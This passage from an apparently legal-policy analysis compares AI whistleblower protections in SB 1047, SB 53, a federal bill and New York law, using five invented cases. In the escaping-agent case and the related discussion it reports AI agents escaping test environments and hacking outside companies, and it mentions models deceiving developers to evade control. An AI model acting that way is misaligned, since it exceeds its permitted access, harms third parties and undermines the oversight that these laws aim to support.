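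California's main advantage is speed. The researcher could ask a court for a temporary injunction, which might include her return to work. She would need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had retaliated. The judge must consider whether her dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal would not suspend the order. Under the aviation law, the Labor Department can also order reinstatement before a final decision, but only after investigating.

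An arbitration agreement could deprive a Californian of some of these benefits. Many employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. California tried to ban such requirements, but a court order stops it from enforcing the ban against agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. An employee who signed such an agreement might have to argue her SB 53 claim in private. The federal bill would let her refuse arbitration, and a jury could hear in public why she thought the model was dangerous.

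## Fixed thresholds or an open standard: the definitions applied to test cases

SB 1047 and SB 53 define a reportable danger largely by how much harm it could do. The federal bill and section 740 of New York's Labor Law ask instead whether the danger is substantial and specific. Five invented cases help to compare the two approaches:

1. A company is about to release a model. There is a 2 percent chance that the model will give someone expert help with a biological weapon that kills 5,000 people.
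2. A model is likely to help criminals carry out a cyberattack that costs $2 billion. The criminals would direct every step.
3. A chatbot has contributed to 60 separate deaths over a year.
4. An agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) is likely to leave its test environment and enter other organizations' systems. The losses would come to about $20 million, and nobody would be hurt.
5. A company guards a model's weights poorly, but nobody has stolen them.

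In each case, a safety employee has sound evidence and writes to an official the law allows her to tell. Nobody has broken a law. Her managers have known about the danger for weeks and decided to do nothing, so she can report their inaction as a failure to respond under the federal bill, and she has given the notice New York requires.

The table shows whether each text would probably protect her, along with the words the answer depends on. These answers are inferences from the wording, not court rulings.

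| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53's danger clause | Federal bill | New York section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological weapon, 2 percent chance | Probably: "unreasonable risk" | Probably: "foreseeable and material risk" | Unclear: "substantial and specific danger" | Unclear: "substantial and specific danger" |
| 2. Human-directed cyberattack | Yes, if the target is "critical infrastructure" | No: "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Probably: "national security" | Unclear: "public health or safety" |
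| 3. Sixty separate deaths | Unclear: "mass casualties" | No: "a single incident" | Yes: "substantial and specific danger" | Yes: "substantial and specific danger" |
| 4. Escaping agent | No: at least $500 million | No: more than $1 billion | Unclear: "public safety" and "national security" | Unclear: "public health or safety" |
| 5. Poorly guarded weights | Unclear: "critical harm" | Unclear: "catastrophic risk" | Yes: "could potentially allow" | Unclear: "specific" |

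### How the wording decides each case

**The biological weapon.** SB 1047 suits this employee best because a court can find a small chance of enormous harm unreasonable. A 2 percent chance of 5,000 deaths is 100 expected deaths. If a court valued each death at $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected loss would be $1 billion. Under Learned Hand's formula, the risk would be unreasonable if the company could remove it for less than that and chose not to.

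Under SB 53, the possible toll is a hundred times the threshold and the model's conduct is on the list. The remaining obstacle is the phrase "specific and substantial danger", because a judge could follow the federal courts, which are reluctant to protect warnings about improbable harms. But SB 53 ties the phrase to a "foreseeable and material risk", and requiring a catastrophe to be probable would leave that definition with little effect. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also calls for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which suggests that the size of a harm can make up for a low probability.

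The federal bill and New York's law give her less support. Neither has a definition that covers low-probability risks, and most people would call a 2 percent chance improbable. She could cite the 1978 Senate committee's example of the reactor engineer, who did not have to show that an accident was likely. The federal bill's words "may pose" would also help her. Still, the federal standard looks worse suited to this uncertain risk than California's, contrary to the general view of Sayidali and colleagues.

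**The cyberattack.** The $2 billion loss is four times SB 1047's threshold and twice SB 53's. SB 1047 would have covered an attack on a power grid or a hospital network if the model gave precise instructions for it. For an attack on a chain of clothing stores, the employee would have had to argue that the loss was a comparably grave harm to public safety and security. Short accounts of the bill tended to omit this condition. *Guide to SB 1047*, a summary by the blogger Zvi, described critical harm as "mass casualties or incidents causing $500 million or more in damages". An employee who relied on that summary might have thought that any attack causing enough financial damage qualified.

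SB 53 excludes the case because people direct the attack. The open texts apply regardless of who directs it, but they don't mention property. An attack that costs $2 billion will usually disrupt something the public depends on, and the federal bill's reference to national security should then cover it. New York's law has no such reference, so if the attack only drained bank accounts, an employee there would have to persuade a court that a financial loss endangers public safety.

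**The deaths linked to a chatbot.** New York's law and the federal bill clearly cover this case, since the deaths have happened and the company knows about them. SB 53 excludes it because the 60 deaths, though above the law's threshold of 50, did not arise from one incident.

SB 1047 has no "single incident" rule, but it leaves unclear whether 60 deaths in 60 places count as "mass casualties". She would also have to fit the deaths into one of the bill's four kinds of harm. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, so if some of the deaths were suicides, she could argue that the model, acting with limited human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. She would be unwise to risk her job on such an ingenious argument.

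**The escaping agent.** The $20 million loss in this test case is invented, but an incident of this kind occurred in July 2026, when an agent escaped from an OpenAI evaluation and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

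That loss is 4 percent of SB 1047's threshold and 2 percent of SB 53's, so neither would protect the employee. SB 53 lists evading a developer's control among the kinds of conduct it covers, but it also requires the harm. The open texts have no minimum loss, and "likely" should meet their likelihood requirement. It is unclear whether an intrusion that injures nobody endangers public safety. The employee might argue that a model able to break into one company could break into a hospital next. A court might accept that argument or reject it as speculation about a different event. Under the federal bill, she could again make a second argument, based on national security.

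The federal bill's separate clause on security vulnerabilities protects a report that a model's weights are poorly guarded, whatever a thief might do with the model, as long as the model is near the state of the art.

Under the other three texts, the answer depends on what the model can do. SB 53 covers the "storage" of a model, so poor security might pose a catastrophic risk if a thief could use the weights to get expert help with a nerve agent, but not if the model can only write advertising copy. In New York, she would also need reason to think that a theft was more than a remote possibility.

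She might avoid this difficulty in California by reporting a violation instead. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, and the final act also covers this subject. If her company had published a description of strong security but left the weights on an open server, any employee could report the discrepancy.

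### The argument for thresholds

Supporters of a threshold can argue that it gives both sides certainty, directs attention to the gravest harms, reduces the number of weak reports and protects confidential information.

The table partly supports the claim about certainty. SB 53's danger clause gives a fairly firm answer in four cases, while New York's law does so in only one. A lawyer could therefore advise a Californian employee with more confidence, but in three of those four cases the advice would be that the clause doesn't protect her. Knowing this helps an employer decide whom it may dismiss, but mostly gives an employee a reason to keep quiet.

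The thresholds also add less certainty than they seem to. SB 53 excludes the cyberattack because criminals direct it and the chatbot deaths because they are separate incidents, and it would exclude both even without a threshold. Only the escaping agent is excluded because the harm is too small, and that answer is clear only because the test case gives the amount of the loss. An employee who found the weakness before the July 2026 evaluation would not have known whether the damage would be $20 million or $2 billion.

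The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told the committee that the July draft of SB 53 lacked "clear and objective thresholds", although the draft already contained the figures of 100 people and $1 billion. The group also criticized the phrase "materially likely", which does not appear in the committee's summary of that draft. It called the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk a year before OpenAI's agent left its test environment.

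The Chamber of Progress complained about whistleblowers' subjective judgment, but most of its letter concerned safety plans and transparency reports. So did the objections from the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which wanted companies' safety plans to leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats. Neither group compared a threshold with an open standard for a ban on retaliation in its published comments. No named industry body appears to have done so for the federal bill either, so this section's argument for thresholds is partly a reconstruction.

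The committee defended the threshold in SB 53 as a way to capture only the most dire situations. It does that in the case of the biological weapon. But the law's limits on the kind of conduct and the number of incidents exclude the cyberattack, which would do twice the required damage, and the chatbot, which has contributed to more deaths than the law requires. A law meant to single out the gravest harms should not exclude both.

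Deciding which dangers officials should investigate first is also different from deciding which reports an employer may punish. The attorney general can put a report about 5,000 possible deaths ahead of one about $20 million in losses without a rule that lets an employer fire the person who wrote the less urgent report.

**Weak reports.** A casualty threshold screens reports by the size of the harm, not the quality of the evidence. If a person claims, based on a rumor, that a model will kill a million people, her claim meets the threshold, and only the requirement of reasonable cause excludes her. But an employee with server logs, photographs and a written admission from the security team may fall outside SB 53 because she can't say what the exposed model would do if someone stole it.

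Officials could still receive more reports under an open standard than they can handle. The best evidence would be a count of reports under laws that already protect warnings of danger, such as the federal employees' statute or New York's law, which has protected them since 2022. Neither the committee nor LawAI nor the AI Whistleblower Initiative provides one. The Initiative accepted that legislators might not want "hundreds of reports about small risks", but guessed that only hundreds or low thousands of people could report at all.

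As a rough calculation from that guess, if 2,000 people were in a position to report and one in fifty did so each year, officials would receive 40 reports a year. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for its duties under SB 53, so each would have five reports a year along with other work. The real pool may be larger. Lau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 about having the option to buy time to deal with AI risks, though many of them may know nothing that an official could use.

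This reassurance applies to a law limited to frontier developers. The federal bill covers almost any employer that uses AI, so the number of possible reporters could run into the millions. The fear of too many reports is most likely to be justified there, and legislators could address it by covering fewer employers while leaving the standard open.

Companies can also reduce unnecessary reports. LawAI points out that a developer has a reason to tell staff when it has reported an incident to the state, because employees who don't know might report it for failing to do so. SB 53 requires large developers to give monthly updates to anyone who reports through their anonymous channels. An employee who learns in the first update that the company has fixed the problem has no reason to write to the attorney general.

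**Confidential information.** A casualty threshold does little to address the worries about trade secrets and bad publicity that Sunny Gandhi attributed to AI companies. The most sensitive file in the five cases is probably the test record in the biological weapon case, which might show how to get dangerous instructions out of the model. SB 53 probably lets the employee send that record to the attorney general, but it doesn't protect her for reporting the chatbot deaths, which she could describe without revealing anything about how the model works.

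How officials handle a report matters more. LawAI writes that the channels to the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services have no confidentiality requirement. That seems too strong for the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which the July draft let employees use to report catastrophic risks. According to the committee, existing law requires officials to keep the information and the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during their initial review of a call. Legislators could extend this protection beyond the initial review without changing the definition of a reportable danger.

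### The argument for an open standard

Supporters of an open standard argue that insiders can't calculate casualties. The AI Whistleblower Initiative asked what would happen to a researcher who had reasonable cause to expect $500 million in damage when the bill required $1 billion. The bill's wording would not protect her, and few researchers could predict in advance which of the two amounts to expect.

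The claim holds for the agent and the exposed weights, where the harm depends on what a model or a thief does next, but not for the chatbot, where anyone with access to the company's records can count the deaths. An open standard also requires prediction. The employee who reports the biological weapon can easily show that the harm would be large, but under "substantial and specific" she must also show that it is likely and near. That may be just as hard to estimate, and being honest about the 2 percent could count against her.

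**Early warnings.** A warning is most useful while it is still easy to act on. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI said after the July 2026 incident that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. People inside the company could have known this beforehand. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew where the attack had come from, so its staff could hardly have warned about the safeguards.

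The committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, which warns that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but that governments may act too late if they wait for stronger evidence. A ban on retaliation largely avoids this problem. It doesn't require a company to change its product based on a guess, and it gives officials more evidence to decide whether to require anything.

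But the open standard does not protect early warnings especially well. Under New York's law, the result is clear only for the chatbot, where 60 people have already died. It is unclear for the biological weapon, the agent and the weights, where nobody has yet been harmed. The federal rulings similarly favor employees who can point to past harm or to detailed signs of future harm.

Of the provisions in the table, the federal bill's clause on security vulnerabilities protects early warnings most clearly. It contains neither a casualty threshold nor the phrase "substantial and specific danger". It covers a condition, a lapse that could let someone acquire the model, regardless of the harm that might follow. Legislators could write similar clauses for other conditions that insiders can observe directly, such as a test environment with a route to the open internet or a safeguard that has failed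 its own test. Such a clause in any of the four texts would have protected a warning about the agent.

**The test of reasonable belief.** Supporters also say that a threshold is unnecessary because the test of reasonable belief already screens out weak reports. The five cases alone can't confirm this, since each assumes sound evidence. But if the employee had only heard a colleague joke about the agent escaping, none of the four texts would protect her, whatever loss she feared, because no facts would support her belief.

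This screening happens in court, after the employee has sent her report and lost her job. Officials still have to read the weak reports that arrive, and the screening reduces their number only by discouraging people from sending them. Under SB 53 the employee also needs grounds for her belief about the size of the harm, so the test that excludes a rumor can also exclude a well-documented fault whose consequences nobody can measure. An open standard requires her to establish fewer things.

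### Proposals for rewriting SB 53

Critics have proposed several changes to SB 53, but the test cases show that some would achieve less than they appear to. The critics do not propose exact figures, so those in the first row are examples.

| Change to SB 53 | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10 people or $10 million | The escaping agent moves from "no" to "unclear" |
| Drop "single incident" | Probably none |
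| Add a catch-all for other kinds of conduct | The cyberattack moves from "no" to "unclear" |
| Drop "single incident" and add a catch-all | The cyberattack moves to "unclear" and the chatbot deaths to "probably" |
| Protect warnings about possible critical safety incidents | The poorly guarded weights move to "probably" and the escaping agent to "unclear" |
| Add advice services | None directly |

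**Lower thresholds.** The AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted lower thresholds so that employees would not stay silent about real catastrophes because they doubted that the harm would meet the threshold. A cut beyond the one legislators made in 2025 would help employees who are unsure how much harm a danger could do, because more of the plausible outcomes would exceed the threshold. Among the test cases, it would affect only the one about the agent, and the employee there would still have to show a danger to "public health or safety".

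Removing the thresholds altogether would have the same effect on these cases, since the limits on conduct and incidents would remain. The employee would have something close to New York's standard, but restricted to three kinds of model behavior. That would be odd, because it would cover a model that could injure one person by escaping but not one that helped criminals black out a city.

The Initiative also wanted the law to protect good-faith reports about risks that later prove to be below the threshold. SB 53 already protects an employee who had reasonable cause to expect a larger harm, but the proposal would help someone who has good evidence of a fault and only a hunch about its scale. Legislators could require reasonable cause for the belief that a danger exists, but only good faith for the belief that it is large enough to meet the threshold. Under that rule, the employee who finds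 exposed weights would be protected in reporting them if she honestly feared a catastrophe, while a person with no evidence of any fault would remain unprotected.

Deleting the "single incident" requirement would probably not protect an employee who reports the chatbot deaths, even though LawAI criticized the requirement because of scattered harms like these. The chatbot did not help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape anyone's control, and a court is unlikely to say that its conversations would be murder or assault if a person had them. The employee would also need the AI Whistleblower Initiative's catch-all category.

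The deletion would also create a problem, because whether a product crosses the threshold would depend partly on how many people use it. Suppose a chatbot contributes to one death a year for every 10 million users. With 100 million users it contributes to 10 deaths a year, and with 600 million to 60. The risk to each user is the same, but the chatbot crosses the threshold only in the second case. Given enough years, almost any widely used product would cross it. Legislators could limit this by counting only harms that come from the same defect within twelve months. They could also restore the July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". That would help with an escaped model that causes a series of small accidents, but 60 conversations with 60 strangers would probably not count as one course of conduct.

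**Warnings about critical safety incidents.** LawAI also criticizes SB 53 because it requires companies to report critical safety incidents but does not protect employees who warn, even internally, that one may happen. This omission is strange, because the law covers employees based on their responsibility for the risk of these incidents. When a covered employee finds such a risk in her work, the danger clause protects her report only if the risk is also catastrophic.

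Protecting these warnings would help most in the case of the exposed weights. Under the whistleblower chapter, unauthorized access to weights is a critical safety incident if it causes any loss of property. The committee's July amendments defined property to include intangible property, so a theft of the weights would probably be a loss in itself. The whistleblower could therefore report the poor security of the weights without guessing what a thief might do with them.

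The agent's case is still hard to fit within the definitions. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this agent would hurt nobody. She could cite the entry for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but she would need evidence of both deception and increased catastrophic risk. That entry also excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the company might say that a cybersecurity test was designed to see what the agent would break into.

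Supporters of the casualty threshold could object that this change would remove much of it. A loss of control that injured one person is a critical safety incident, so an employee could report the risk of a single injury. But legislators have already decided that the state needs to hear about such an injury within 15 days, and it is hard to see why they would want to hear about it only afterwards. The House of Representatives' version of the annual defense bill included a reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, with whistleblower protections, according to Lau and colleagues. Because such a program takes reports of vulnerabilities as well as incidents, people can report a fault before it does damage.

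**Advice before reporting.** The AI Whistleblower Initiative proposed services that would help insiders judge the scale of a risk before they report it, with legal protection for the consultation. The group has an interest in the proposal because it runs Third Opinion, a service for concerned insiders, but insiders do need protected advice. SB 53 doesn't list outside specialists in biological weapons among the people a covered employee can tell, so a researcher who showed one a test result could lose her job for breaking confidentiality before she had decided whether to report anything.

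Advice would not change the answers for the cyberattack or the chatbot deaths, because a better estimate doesn't alter who directed an attack or how many incidents there were. It could help a great deal in the cases of the biological weapon, the agent and the weights. An adviser might know whether a 2 percent estimate is credible, or what a stolen model of that kind could do, and that information might give the employee the reasonable cause she lacked. Sometimes an adviser would tell her the danger was not serious, which would spare officials a weak report.

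Advice is most useful in the cases that involve the most sensitive information. Details of a working biological weapon, for example, would be safer with a government office that has secure systems than with a small charity that uses ordinary email. LawAI and the Initiative both say that the officials who receive reports need technical experts anyway. Some employees would hesitate to approach an official before they had decided what to do, so independent advisers could still handle less dangerous material or discuss a problem in general terms.

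The law would also have to specify when protection begins. If it begins only when she submits a report, her company could fire her as soon as she calls for advice. The protection would therefore have to cover the call, even if the adviser tells her she has nothing to report.
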